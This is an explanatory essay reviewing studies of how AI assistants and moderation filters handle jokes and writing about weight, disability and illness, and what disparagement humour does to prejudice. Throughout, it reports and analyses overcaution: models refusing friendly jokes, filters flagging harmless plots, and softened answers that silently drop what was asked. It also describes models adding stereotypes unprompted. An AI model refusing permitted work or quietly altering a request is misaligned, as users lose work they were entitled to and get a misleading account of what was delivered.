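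The clearest Speaker Effects occur when speaker and target share a trait. When a fat speaker joked about a fat person, refusal rates fell by 31.25 points in Claude, 45 in GPT-4o and DeepSeek, and 32.5 in Gemini, compared with requests that named no speaker. Averaged over the five models, this was the largest fall for any of the 33 identities. For physically disabled speakers, refusal rates fell by less in GPT-4o (26.25 points) and DeepSeek (23.75).

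This is encouraging for the person who wants the birthday limerick and has told the assistant that they are fat. Their situation is slightly different, though, because the fat target in these templates may be someone else. In one template, the speaker asks for a mocking joke to say to the target.

### How many harmless jokes the models withheld

A gap of 40 points could mean that the model refuses to insult fat people but agrees to insult thin people, or that it refuses even friendly jokes about fat people. Kim and colleagues balanced their templates between benign and malicious requests but don't report separate refusal rates for each type.

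Their tables do set a lower limit on the number of friendly jokes withheld. DeepSeek's refusal rate for jokes about skinny people fell by 40 points when the speaker was also skinny. A rate can't fall below zero, so it must have been at least 40% when the request named no speaker. The rate for jokes about fat people was 33.75 points higher, so it was at least 73.75%, or 59 of the 80 requests. Only 40 of the 80 were malicious, so even if DeepSeek refused all of those, it also failed to fulfil at least 19 of the 40 benign requests for a joke about a fat person.

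The same reasoning gives a minimum of 14 of the 40 for GPT-4o, 10 for Claude and 2 for Gemini, but no useful minimum for Grok. The real numbers are probably higher, because the calculation assumes that the models refused every malicious request and never refused a skinny speaker's joke about a skinny person. The four models with a useful minimum therefore refused at least some requests about weight that asked for nothing unkind.

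### What counts as a refusal

Kim and colleagues count softened answers as refusals too, and they distinguish four types:

- A direct refusal declines and offers nothing else.
- A suggested alternative declines and proposes a different kind of joke without writing one.
- An explicit alternative declines and then supplies a different joke.
- An implicit alternative supplies a joke that doesn't fit the request, without admitting it.

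The models differed considerably in how they refused. Of Claude's refusals, 86.7% were direct. DeepSeek suggested an alternative direction in 72.9% of its refusals. GPT-4o declined directly in 42.4% of its refusals and wrote a different joke in 34.5%. Two models with the same refusal rate could therefore give users quite different responses.

The type of refusal also varied with the groups involved. When GPT-4o refused a white speaker's joke about a black person, 62.7% of its refusals were direct. When it refused a black speaker's joke about a white person, 25% were direct and 47.5% came with a substitute joke. Refusal rates alone would therefore understate how differently it treated the two requests.

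GPT-4o also scored the answers, including its own, but this is probably one of the smaller problems with the study. Kim and colleagues had Llama-3-70B rescore all 61,600 answers. The two models agreed on 94% to 95% of labels, and the direction of the gap matched in 42 of 44 pairs, including all 18 with gaps above 20 points. A human annotator who scored 1,540 answers agreed with GPT-4o on 96.9% of them.

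The judge's criteria matter more, because they excluded whether a joke was funny. A model that wrote sharp jokes about thin people and feeble ones about fat people would therefore show no disparity.

### Templates compared with real requests

People seldom ask for a joke "from a skinny that mocks a fat", and such unusual wording can affect a model's answer. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, found a distortion of this kind in a different task. They had models label sentences as positive, neutral or negative, changing only the race each sentence mentioned. The models were unusually likely to mislabel harmless sentences as negative when they mentioned white people.

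The researchers doubt that this shows real hostility to white people. They suspect, but have not confirmed, that the cause is what linguists call markedness, the habit of stating a characteristic only when it departs from an assumed default. American writers often leave whiteness unstated, so a phrase like "a White cartoonist" is unusual in the text that models learn from.

"Able-bodied" has the same problem, probably in a worse form, because people mostly use the word when discussing disability. A request for an able-bodied person's joke about a disabled person resembles an example from discrimination training, and a model might refuse it partly for that reason. But the unusual word could also make a model more likely to refuse jokes about able-bodied people, which would shrink the measured gap. Kohankhaki and colleagues studied race and sentiment, so we can only guess how far their result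 applies to jokes about disability.

"Skinny" is a flawed comparison for a different reason, because it is mildly insulting itself. A request that doesn't mention the person's weight would be a neutral baseline. The word "fat" could also affect the response, since some people use it to describe themselves and others hear it only as an insult. A model may respond differently to "obese", "overweight" or "plus-size".

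The pieces requested in the templates are also very short, often a single joke or a one-liner. A few templates mention satire. In one, which Kim and colleagues class as malicious, a speechwriter working on a satirical speech wants a joke attacking somebody's cultural customs. None of the examples they print is a request for a poem or for anything as long as the clinic sketch, where the assistant would have to sustain a cruel narrator for several pages and keep the target clear.

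### Hostile requests about 41 groups

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, ran a larger swap test with longer forms of writing, including essays, dialogues and blog posts. They filled 800 templates from an existing collection of mostly synthetic requests with the names of 41 groups, defined by gender, sexual orientation, religion or nationality. None of the groups is defined by weight, disability or illness. A conference version of the paper appeared in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026.

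The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and every request was meant to be harmful. By nationality, the models refused most often to write about Mexicans and least often to write about Americans, Canadians and the French. Refusal rates by gender were highest for transgender men and transgender women and lowest for men and women. Among religious groups, every model refused most often for Jews and Muslims and least often for Taoists.

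Taoists have little power in the countries where these models are made. The training data may contain few warnings about insulting them. If so, refusals depend on what is described as dangerous in the training data as well as on who holds power. When people often mock a trait but rarely discuss that mockery as prejudice, the models might do little to protect those who have it.

The exception was GPT-4o on gender, where Khorramrouz and Levy found no significant difference, but Kim and colleagues found a 25-point gap between jokes about women and jokes about men. The designs differ in several ways, but the harshness of the requests may explain part of this. When Khorramrouz and Levy had people check a sample of 500 answers, 86% were refusals. A model that refuses nearly everything can't treat groups very differently. Half of Kim and colleagues' requests were friendly, and on those the target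 group can more easily affect whether the model refuses. Most requests for comic verse are probably closer to the friendly ones.

Khorramrouz and Levy also score answers differently. They count an answer that supplies the text with a disclaimer as a partial refusal, whereas Kim and colleagues ignore disclaimers and would count it as compliance, so percentages from the two studies aren't directly comparable. Khorramrouz and Levy's sorting was reliable for outright refusals but poor for the rest, and their two human annotators agreed on only about half of the partial refusals.

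One of their printed examples also shows how hard it is to label a request as harmful. The request is for a situation in which peers mock physically disabled Japanese people. The response is a short scene about a schoolboy with cerebral palsy whose classmates imitate his walk, and it focuses on his shame and anger. Annotators are told to count this as compliance with a toxic request, but a novelist could use much the same scene in a book against bullying.

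### Audits that include disability and mental illness

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models. It measured how often each model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones, and found almost no relation between the two rates. One of its four sets of prompts, ToxiGen, contains statements about mental and physical disability as well as race and religion.

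The prompts about each group are different, so this is not a swap test, and refusal rates can differ even when a model treats the groups alike. Suppose a model refuses half of all hostile prompts and no harmless ones, whatever the group. If 80% of the prompts about one group are hostile and 20% of those about another, its refusal rates will be 40% and 10%. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by recalculating each group's rate as if all groups had the same mix of hostile and harmless prompts. The correction was small, at most about one percentage point in Llama-3-8B and two in Teuken, a European model.

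They conclude that models overprotect prominent racial and religious groups and underprotect disabled people. The evidence for overprotection is fairly good. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jews and 11.5% of those about Latinos, and two judge models gave nearly the same refusal figures. In one case, Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

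The evidence that disabled people get less protection is weaker than the abstract suggests. The most striking figure comes from Airavata, a small Indian model that complied with 9% of harmful prompts about mental disability. Most of the better-known models complied with well under 1% of ToxiGen's harmful prompts. Llama-3.1-8B did worst on prompts about women, and DeepSeek-R1-7B on prompts about Jews.

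The judges' ratings also differed on harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B's overall rate was 0.11% under one judge and 1.12% under the other, a difference larger than the gaps between groups that Al Hasan and Biswas report for that model. These results do not establish that current assistants readily write cruel jokes about mental illness.

The result also doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues, who found strong protection for disabled targets, because they asked for jokes, used mostly larger commercial models, and also counted refusals of friendly requests. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) studies differences that arise when the model adopts a persona, such as a physically disabled or an able-bodied person. Its tasks involve judging text, such as whether a sentence is polite, and include no comic writing.

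### Ninety-three stigmas, but no jokes

Psychologists have compiled a list of 93 stigmatized conditions and identities, including obesity, HIV and a criminal record. The list covers far more of the relevant traits than any humour audit does. *Identifying Features Associated with Bias Against 93 Stigmatized Groups in Language Models* (Gueorguieva and Caliskan, 2025) uses it to test three small models on 37 social situations. In one, a doctor asks whether to refuse a new patient who has a particular stigma, and the model has to answer yes or no.

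The models gave biased answers in 60% of cases for stigmas that people see as threatening, such as having HIV or belonging to a gang, and in 11% for sociodemographic ones such as old age. Obesity is in a different cluster, made up of traits that people see as visible, disruptive and partly the person's own doing. The results suggest that a swap test on jokes might find large differences between illnesses, such as between an infectious disease and a bad back.

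They can't show whether it would, because Gueorguieva and Caliskan counted an answer as unbiased when the model said neither yes nor no. That is sensible if the aim is to catch prejudiced advice, but a model could decline every question about people with HIV and answer every question about old people, and the results wouldn't show it.

*SDARE-Bench* (September 2026) also covers 93 types of stigma. It tests how models respond when stigma comes up in a conversation, including a group chat, and doesn't measure refusals of creative requests. However, it notes that fixed-format tests become less informative as newer models learn to suppress openly harmful answers. The same may be true of templates that use openly hostile words like "mock" and "belittle".

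Nobody appears to have published a swap test of humour on the assistants in use at the end of 2026, or one of any date that covers jokes about cancer, depression or other illnesses. Such a test could use 80 templates for each of the 93 stigmas, with no speaker named. That would take 7,440 requests per model, fewer than the 12,320 that Kim and colleagues sent to each of theirs. Researchers would have to rewrite the templates first, because asking for a lighthearted joke about a person's hairstyle is a different request when the person is in chemotherapy.

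## Harmless writing blocked, stereotypes written

A refusal rate doesn't show whether the refused writing would have hurt anyone, or what the assistant wrote when it agreed. A filter may block a poem about a hospital ward because it mentions chemotherapy and death, although the poem insults nobody. Or an assistant may agree to write a sketch about a hospital canteen and make the greedy customer fat, although the user never mentioned weight. The first error raises the refusal rate, but the second doesn't change it. A company that trained its model only to refuse less could therefore lower its refusal rate while the model produced more fat jokes.

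### How a filter learns to distrust a word

The older kind of moderation filter is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples. Its makers collect online comments and pay people to mark each one as abusive or acceptable. Training then adjusts the classifier until its scores match those labels as closely as possible. Its makers don't specify which words matter. If "deaf" appears more often in abusive comments than in acceptable ones, the classifier makes fewer mistakes in training by raising the score of any comment that contains it.

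Suppose a classifier is trained on a million comments, 10% of which are abusive. The word "deaf" appears in 1,000 of the million, and 450 of those are abusive because strangers arguing online often use the word as a taunt. A long comment usually contains other clues, but "I am deaf" contains almost none, so the classifier would give it a score close to 0.45. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, an audit by Grace Proebsting and colleagues, found that OpenAI's filter flagged text as hate at a score of about 0.40, and a filter with that threshold would flag the sentence.

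The counts in this example are invented, but Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues measured the effect for disability in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (2020). They used Perspective, a comment filter from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1. "I am a person" scored 0.08 and "I am a tall person" scored 0.03. The score rose to 0.39 with "a blind person", 0.44 with "a deaf person" and 0.62 with "a person with mental illness". The researchers also found that online comments about mental illness discussed gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction unusually often. A classifier can therefore learn to score the phrase "mental illness" as toxic even if nobody uses it as an insult.

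One remedy is to add many harmless sentences containing the same words to the training data. OpenAI did this with sentences generated from templates, and its filter did well when tested on templated text. Proebsting and colleagues gave it short phrases with identity words swapped in, and it flagged none of the acceptable ones about disability.

Some newer filters are general language models that follow a written policy. They don't depend on labelled comments in the same way, but they do have associations from pre-training. The policy that Proebsting and colleagues gave Llama Guard, Meta's filter, prohibits demeaning people for a disability but doesn't mention weight.

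### Television plots as a test

Short sentences are a poor substitute for the clinic sketch. Fiction contains murders, insults and unpleasant people, and a filter has to distinguish a story about cruelty from an act of cruelty. Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, using 100 popular American television shows. They asked ChatGPT to write scripts from summaries of first-season episodes, then ran the summaries and the scripts through OpenAI's filter. They also tested 81 real scripts from the same shows for comparison.

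The filter flagged about 18% of ChatGPT's scripts and 69% of the real television scripts. Violence accounted for much of this, as Ian Scheffler reported for Penn Today, and crime and horror shows were often flagged. Penn Engineering's *Censoring Creativity* (2024) noted that the filter flagged even some PG-rated scripts. ChatGPT's scripts were flagged less often partly because they were tamer, with less sexual content than the originals.

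That audit left open whether shows about some groups fared worse than others. To find out, several of the same researchers worked with Proebsting to compare five filters on nine identity groups, including disability. They collected about 544,000 short comments and similar texts, and about 24,000 longer texts, mostly plot summaries of films and television episodes. They used age ratings to decide which summaries a filter should pass, counting anything rated PG-13 or TV-14 or below as acceptable.

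For each group they calculated how often a filter wrongly flagged acceptable text about that group, and divided it by how often the filter wrongly flagged acceptable text in general:

$$\text{suppression}_i = \frac{P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{acceptable, about group } i)}{P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{acceptable})}$$

A value of 1 means the group fares no worse than average, and a value of 2 means the filter makes twice as many mistakes about it. The table gives the figures for disability. Google's filter and Perspective return scores rather than flags, so their ratios compare median scores.

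| Filter | Acceptable longer texts flagged | Disability ratio, longer texts | Disability ratio, templates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 3% | 2.88 | 0.00 |
| Claude with a moderation prompt | 8% | 1.28 | 0.89 |
| Llama Guard | 6% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Google Cloud | Scores only | 1.31 | 1.65 |
| Perspective | Scores only | 0.97 | 2.92 |

In the last two columns, OpenAI's filter looked perfect on templates but was the worst of the five on plots, while Perspective was the worst on templates and close to even on plots. So a filter can pass a swap test made of short sentences and still hinder somebody writing a film about a blind man. A filter can also do badly on that test and treat plots almost evenly.

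The ratios can mislead too. Multiplying them by the overall rates shows that OpenAI's filter wrongly flagged roughly 9% of the acceptable longer texts about disability, and Claude roughly 10%. Claude's ratio is lower only because it flagged more texts overall. A writer whose plot is blocked probably cares more about how often that happens than about whether other people's plots are blocked as well.

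Words like "blind" probably cause only a small part of the extra flags on longer texts. OpenAI's filter had its highest ratio, 5.05, for texts about men, and the word "man" is unlikely to trigger a filter. When Proebsting and colleagues read 50 of the longer texts that this filter had wrongly flagged, 29 contained violence, 25 contained sexual content and 7 contained biased speech about a group. The filter may therefore flag a thriller with a deaf witness because of the murder. In the researchers' regression, which controlled for text length, type of text and the other identity groups, the odds that OpenAI's filter would wrongly flag a text were about 14% lower if the text concerned disability. But short texts outnumbered longer ones by more than twenty to one in that regression, so it is weak evidence about fiction.

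Filters with separate categories were more likely to flag text as self-harm if it related to disability. This is partly because the disability group includes depression and other mental disorders, and films about those often deal with suicide. The ward poem is still at risk of being wrongly flagged, because it is bleak, concerns a failing body and may joke about dying. The clinic sketch is at risk because of its length, since every filter except Llama Guard wrongly flagged longer texts more often.

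Other mistakes have no obvious cause. One of the acceptable texts that Perspective scored highest was a summary of a cartoon in which Peppa Pig and her brother dress up as their parents and make them laugh.

There is no separate figure for body weight. The researchers sorted television shows with the help of Wikipedia categories and included "Obesity in television" in their disability group, so the ratio covers some plots about fat people, but these can't be separated out. The comparison of seven systems by Fasching and Lelkes offers a hint. The Annenberg School for Communication reports that the systems agreed more closely about race, gender and sexual orientation than about groups defined by education, interests or class. Filters seem to diverge most on traits that lists of protected characteristics usually omit, such as weight.

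All this evidence is becoming dated. OpenAI released a new filter built on GPT-4o in September 2024, and Proebsting's data use the 11 categories of the previous one. Newer audits test other material. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's, Meta's and Google's filters on real therapy sessions, where people talk about illness in their own words and an interruption could do more harm than blocking a script.

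### Asking for a funnier picture

The second error needs a different kind of experiment, because there are no refusals to count. In *Humor as a window into generative AI bias*, Saumure, De Freitas and Puntoni (2025) had ChatGPT generate images from 150 prompts, asked it to make the images "funnier", and compared who appeared before and after. The audit covered 600 images, and the researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to search the data for a striking result afterwards.

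Fat people, old people and people with visual impairments appeared more often in the funnier versions of the pictures, while racial and gender minorities appeared less often. The request to make a picture funnier mentioned none of these traits, so the change came from what the system associates with humour. A swap test of refusals would have missed this, since ChatGPT made all the requested pictures.

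Saumure and colleagues describe race and gender as "politically sensitive" and the other traits as less so. This suggests that developers may have worked hard to stop their systems from mocking groups when doing so would cause a scandal, and given less attention to the rest. That explanation fits weight well, since company rules rarely mention it. It fits visual impairment less well, because OpenAI's hate rule names disability. Being listed as a protected trait wasn't enough to keep visual impairment out of the funny pictures in the way that racial minorities were kept out.

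The fall in racial and gender minorities isn't plainly good either. The experiment doesn't distinguish between a system that avoids making a black woman the butt of a joke, which is welcome, and one that leaves her out of comic scenes altogether, so that she can't be the one making the joke either. The result also may not carry over to limericks. ChatGPT passed these requests to an image generator trained on captioned pictures, and a picture has to give its characters some kind of body, whereas a limerick doesn't have to mention one.

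### Whether stereotypes score as funnier

Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Undermines Safety*, looked for the same tendency in text. They took the openings of 10,000 Reddit jokes that a classifier had marked as stereotypical. Each opening was harmless on its own, so any stereotype in the finished joke had to come from the model. Six fairly small open models wrote five endings for each opening.

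The classifier labelled about 55% of the finished jokes as stereotypical, and 59% when the researchers told the models to speak like a famous comedian. Asking the models to complete the joke without being offensive reduced the share of stereotypical jokes only somewhat, from 61% to 52% in one model and from 61% to 44% in another. Toxicity hardly changed in either. A user who asks for an inoffensive joke may therefore still get a stereotype.

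The paper's best-known figure is that mean humour scores were 10% to 21% higher for stereotypical or toxic jokes. Those seem to be the largest gains in any single model. Averaged over the six models, the score rose about 7%, from 0.834 for jokes without a stereotype to 0.891 for strongly stereotypical ones, and the gain for toxic jokes was nearly the same.

Dogra and colleagues scored jokes with a model trained to predict the logarithm of a joke's upvotes on Reddit, and its predictions correlated with real upvotes at about 0.5. A 7% higher score therefore doesn't mean a joke is 7% funnier, and the score partly reflects what one forum enjoys. The researchers argue that they compared different endings to the same opening, which would rule out better openings as the explanation. That argument looks weak because they kept only the highest-scoring ending for each opening before comparing the averages,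 so within a model, each ending has no other ending to the same opening to compare it with.

In a second measure, a large language model judged the jokes. It rated 81% of the strongly stereotypical jokes "hilarious", compared with 69% of the jokes without a stereotype. The correlation between stereotype and humour was weak, at about 0.10.

The satire task is closer to the clinic sketch. Dogra and colleagues used an existing dataset in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Mistral model had rewritten serious headlines as satire and people had rated whether each was funny. The share of stereotypical headlines rose for all three models, from 8.5% to 13.8% for GPT-4 and from about 9% to 18% for the other two. The toxicity figures are harder to believe, because the model that judged toxicity also treated harmless writing as harmful, marking about 82% of the original, serious headlines as toxic.

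As with the automatic scores, the headlines that people rated funny were more often stereotypical, though this rests on very little data. The percentages work out to 8 stereotypical headlines among the 39 by GPT-4 that people found funny, and 5 among the 55 that they didn't. Across all three models, 25 of 117 funny headlines (21%) and 21 of 158 unfunny ones (13%) were stereotypical, a difference that could be due to chance.

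The study also didn't sort stereotypes by weight or disability. It compared types of stereotype for only one model. In that model, jokes with gender stereotypes had the highest mean score and jokes with racial stereotypes had the lowest, below jokes that mentioned none of the groups. So stereotypes don't always make a joke score better. A developer who rewards a model for laughs, using upvotes or a judge trained on similar material, will probably get more of whichever stereotypes that audience likes. Stereotypes about fat people could well be among them, but that would need to be tested.

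### Comedians and disabled people as judges

Automatic scores can't measure whether a piece is useful to the person who wanted it. In *A Robot Walks into a Bar*, Mirowski and colleagues (2024) asked 20 professional comedians about this in workshops at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023 and online. All of them already used AI in their work, so they were probably better disposed to it than most comedians, but most still found the models poor at helping with comedy. One compared the results to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist", which suggests writing that is both bland and stereotyped.

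Several comedians blamed the filtering. One complained that the jokes weren't even a little offensive. Another argued that outside moderation was unnecessary because "a writer is going to moderate themselves" and leave out anything bad. That is convincing for a professional, but less so for the user with the classroom rhyme, who would use the bad material. A third comedian, whose act has dark passages, couldn't get any dark writing because the model "sort of thought I was going to commit suicide". Filters also tend to treat disability and illness as self-harm, so the writer of the ward poem could easily get the same response. Today's models write much better than those of 2023, so the comedians' criticism of the quality is out of date, but their complaint about control doesn't depend on quality.

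In *"I Wouldn't Say Offensive but..."*, Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues (2023) held 19 focus groups in which 56 disabled participants questioned a chatbot about disability and marked up its answers. Participants rarely called an answer blatantly offensive, but they objected to subtler stereotypes they knew from life and films, such as able-bodied rescuers and disabled people who exist to inspire everyone else. Stella Young, an Australian comedian who used a wheelchair, popularized the term "inspiration porn" for the latter. Each sentence in such answers is kind, so there is nothing for a toxicity filter to flag.

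In a later study, *"Cold, Calculated, and Condescending"*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025) collected 200 social media comments aimed at disabled people and had AI systems and 190 participants rate them. The systems rated the comments as less toxic than disabled participants did. Participants also found the models' explanations of what was wrong with a comment judgmental and lacking in nuance. Because the models were assessing comments, the results don't directly show how they would write a joke, but a model that can't recognize a patronizing remark is unlikely to avoid making one.

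Disabled people face both errors on social media too. Tech Policy Press' *Why Content Moderation Must Account for Disability* describes platforms that leave up abuse of disabled people, often because they don't recognize it as hate speech, while wrongly flagging or removing disabled people's own posts. Making a filter stricter or more lenient across the board would reduce one error and worsen the other, so reducing both requires a filter that is better at distinguishing abuse from harmless writing.

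### What a softened answer costs

A softened answer can commit both errors together, even though it gives the user something and seems to insult nobody. For the birthday limerick, softening often produces a verse about how the user is beautiful at any size. The user wanted to get in first with a joke about their own body, in front of friends who would have laughed with them, and the verse doesn't give them that joke. It also assumes that a fat person needs reassuring, which is pity, one of the stereotypes that the focus groups described.

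A softened draft also causes practical problems because it takes longer to judge than a refusal. A writer who is refused knows immediately and can rephrase the request, try another assistant or write the piece alone. An experienced comedian will see at once that a softened draft has lost the joke, but a beginner may conclude that the idea was weak. In a long piece, the softening adds up. If the assistant makes the narrator of the clinic sketch a bit nicer in every scene, the seller ends up as a rather likeable businessman, and the satire loses its target even though the writer can't point to any one line as censored.

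OpenAI has deliberately moved its models from refusing towards partly helping. It explained the method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) and first used it for GPT-5, released that August. Earlier safety training taught a model to sort requests: comply if the request seemed harmless, refuse if it didn't. That works badly when the same question could come from a careful person or a dangerous one, such as a question about how much energy it takes to ignite a firework. Safe-completion training judges the answer instead of the request. During training, a grader gives each answer a score for helpfulness, h, and another for safety, s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

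$$r = h \times s$$

An unsafe answer gets no credit, however helpful it is. A refusal can get some credit for helpfulness if it gives a good explanation or offers a safe alternative, but a useful partial answer will usually get more.

The limerick can illustrate this with invented scores. Suppose the grader finds the requested verse fully helpful but somewhat demeaning, so that h is 1, s is 0.5 and the reward is 0.5. The softened verse, about turning fifty with no mention of weight, might get 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. A polite refusal might get 0.3 and 1, for a reward of 0.3. Training would then favour the softened verse over both the requested one and the refusal. If the grader instead accepted that people may laugh at themselves and gave the requested verse a safety score of 1, its reward would rise to 1 and training would favour it.

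How much comedy remains under this method depends on how the grader scores the safety of a joke its subject has agreed to, and on whether it scores a limerick without its joke well below 60%. A grader used to factual questions could score that limerick too high. OpenAI built the method mainly around requests for risky information, and nobody seems to have published a test of its effect on humour about weight or illness.

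Disclosure would solve part of the problem. A study of generative AI platforms, reported by the University of Chicago, recommends telling users why content was moderated and, where possible, warning them instead of blocking it. For the limerick, the assistant would need only one sentence to say that it had left the weight out and would put it back if the user wanted.

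## Offence and harm: what jokes and poems about a trait can do

Whether an assistant should take the weight out of the birthday limerick depends on what the original could do to people. It might offend a guest. It might also cause harm, by leaving a guest a little more willing to treat fat people badly or leaving the user feeling worse about their body. People who argue about such jokes often treat evidence of offence as evidence of harm, or the reverse.

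### Who could be harmed, and who is only offended

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others, not because others find their conduct distasteful. He also argued that whether words cause harm can depend on where they are said. In his example, a newspaper should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but someone who shouts it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house may deserve punishment.

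The American philosopher Joel Feinberg made the distinction more exact in the 1980s. Feinberg defined harming people as wrongfully setting back their interests, such as their health, income or reputation, and offending them as wrongfully causing an unpleasant state of mind, such as disgust or embarrassment, which usually passes. Feinberg thought the law could sometimes restrict offensive conduct too, but that lawmakers should first weigh the seriousness of the offence against the value of the conduct. For Feinberg, seriousness depended on how intense and lasting the offence was, how easily people could avoid it and whether they had accepted the risk.

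Mill and Feinberg were writing mainly about coercion. An assistant that declines to write a limerick punishes nobody, so a company can refuse for a weaker reason than a government would need to punish someone. Feinberg's questions still suggest that offence is rarely a good reason for an assistant to refuse. The only person certain to read an assistant's answer is the one who asked for it, whereas a bus passenger can't easily avoid an insulting poster. Some people are upset merely to know that an assistant writes fat jokes, but Feinberg gave that kind of offence very little weight. It is harder to excuse an assistant that adds a greedy fat man to a sketch that didn't need one, because the user had no chance to avoid the character.

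Harm could fall on the people a joke mocks, on others whom its audience then treats worse, or on the writer.

For the people mocked, a single joke mostly causes offence. *Scrutinizing sexism in comedy* cites research in which sexist jokes caused disgust or anger in women, especially those who identified strongly with their gender. Repetition can turn offence into harm. A pupil who stammers and hears the classroom rhyme every day may stop speaking in lessons, and can't easily leave the school. This harm is reason enough to refuse to write the rhyme, whether or not it changes anyone else's opinion of people who stammer.

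If a joke leads its audience to treat people worse, those people may never hear the joke themselves. Most of the research is about them, and so is the main argument for treating some traits differently from others.

### The argument from prejudice

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Disparagement humour makes prejudice seem more acceptable.
2. The effect is stronger for some groups than for others.
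3. A joke that an assistant writes reaches an audience, as other jokes do.
4. An assistant may therefore write jokes about some traits and decline the same jokes about others.

The usual support for the first premise is prejudiced norm theory, which the psychologists Thomas Ford and Mark Ferguson proposed in 2004. According to the theory, listeners who go along with a joke agree not to take its subject seriously. If the joke is about women, they tacitly agree that contempt for women is acceptable in that company. People who already dislike the group go along most readily, and then feel free to act on a dislike they would otherwise have hidden. Writing in The Conversation, Ford compared social norms to a rubber band that sexist humour stretches to include more behaviour.

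The theory doesn't claim that jokes turn kind people into bigots. Ford, Richardson and Petit (2015), in *Disparagement humor and prejudice*, concluded that such humour releases existing prejudice and doesn't create it. This matters for how researchers test the theory. Suppose D is how badly someone treats a member of the group, J is 1 if they have just read jokes about the group and 0 if not, and P is how far their earlier prejudice lies above or below the average:

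$$D = a + bJ + cP + d(J \times P)$$

Here b is the effect of the jokes on a person of average prejudice, and d is how much that effect grows with prejudice. The theory predicts that d is above zero but makes no firm prediction about b, so an experiment that only compares the average reader of jokes with the average non-reader can miss the effect.

### Muslims, terrorists and budget cuts

Ford's team ran three experiments to find out which groups are vulnerable to jokes about them. They expected jokes to have an effect where attitudes towards a group are changing and open prejudice is still common but no longer respectable. They expected no effect for groups such as terrorists, because nearly everyone already feels entitled to despise them without a joke.

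In one experiment, 101 Americans rated their feelings about Muslims. They then imagined themselves among shop workers who were exchanging jokes about Muslims, serious remarks with the same message, or harmless jokes. They next read about a manager who kept a new employee in a burqa away from customers, and reported how bad they would feel about doing the same. Among those who imagined the jokes about Muslims, guilt was about 0.63 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation of extra prejudice. The figure was 0.17 for the serious remarks and 0.07 for the harmless jokes, neither distinguishable from zero.

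In another experiment, researchers asked 162 white heterosexual students to divide budget cuts among student organizations, and told them the university would consider their choices. Prejudice against gay people predicted deeper cuts to a gay and lesbian association after antigay jokes (a slope of 0.61), but not after jokes about racists (0.13) or harmless jokes (0.10). Jokes about racists didn't lead to significantly deeper cuts for an organization devoted to advancing white people.

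In the remaining experiment, 205 people each played the role of a prison warden. Jokes about terrorists made prejudiced participants harsher toward Muslim prisoners, but not toward terrorist prisoners. A joke can therefore affect people other than its target, if the audience associates them with the target.

These results are weaker than they look. The budget experiment had six conditions of about 27 students each, and its key result was only just significant (p = 0.05). In both the budget and prison experiments, the jokes had no detectable effect on the average participant. Participants in the shop experiment also estimated how tolerant other people in the group would be of the manager. According to the theory, the jokes work by changing this impression. The direct test found no significant change (p = 0.19), although a follow-up analysis favoured the theory.

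The pattern did appear again in Santiago, Chile. Mendiburo-Seguel and Ford (2019), in *The effect of disparagement humor on the acceptability of prejudice*, found that people considered prejudice against gay men more acceptable after reading jokes about them than after reading serious insults or no insults. Jokes about politicians, whom residents already felt free to despise, had no such effect. The jokes about gay men also made prejudice seem more acceptable against other groups whose social standing was uncertain.

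### A failed replication

The strongest evidence against the theory comes partly from Manuela Thomae, who had supported it. In 2013 she and a colleague, Viki, reported from a study of 107 participants that sexist jokes made men with hostile attitudes to women more willing to imagine committing rape. McLatchie and Thomae (2023), in *Sexist jokes don't appear to increase rape proclivity among men*, repeated the study twice, with 530 men in total and a plan registered in advance.

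The original study found an extra effect of d = 0.09 in more hostile men, and the replications found −0.12 and −0.04. Pooling all three studies gave a Bayes factor of 0.04, so the data were about 25 times as likely if the jokes had no such effect as if the theory's prediction were correct.

The replications also have weaknesses. They included no attention checks, and participants rated even the control jokes as fairly sexist. Willingness to rape is also an extreme outcome, and jokes might shift milder attitudes without affecting it. McLatchie and Thomae don't regard the whole theory as refuted. Their pooled analysis covers only the original study and their two replications. A meta-analysis of all the experiments on disparagement humour would be more informative, but nobody seems to have published one.

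Even the studies that found an effect measured it in the minutes after a joke. *Exposure to Political Disparagement Humor and Its Impact on Trust in Politicians* notes that experiments on political humour had mostly looked at short-term effects, and adds a follow-up after a week to test how long the effects last. The evidence supports, at most, the claim that jokes about certain groups probably have a modest immediate effect on people who already dislike those groups.

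### Four fat jokes and a film clip

Whether this applies to weight depends partly on how acceptable people already find contempt for fat people. Burmeister and Carels (2015), in *Weight-Related Humor in the Media*, call obesity one of the few stigmatized conditions that people still consider "fair game" for public joking. Healio's *Obesity beliefs, anti-fat attitudes impact reactions to media* (2014) reports that they contrast this with jokes about physical disability, religion and ethnicity, which people often consider in poor taste. It also reports that people's reactions to weight humour depend on how much control they think a person has over body weight.

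Burmeister and Carels later tested the effects of weight jokes in *Disparagement humour and anti-obesity attitudes* (2020). In the first experiment, 271 people read about office workers who shared four fat jokes, four insulting remarks about fat people or four harmless jokes. One of the fat jokes was about a "light eater" who starts eating as soon as it gets light. In the second, 146 people watched either clips from comedies such as *Dodgeball* and *Norbit* or nothing.

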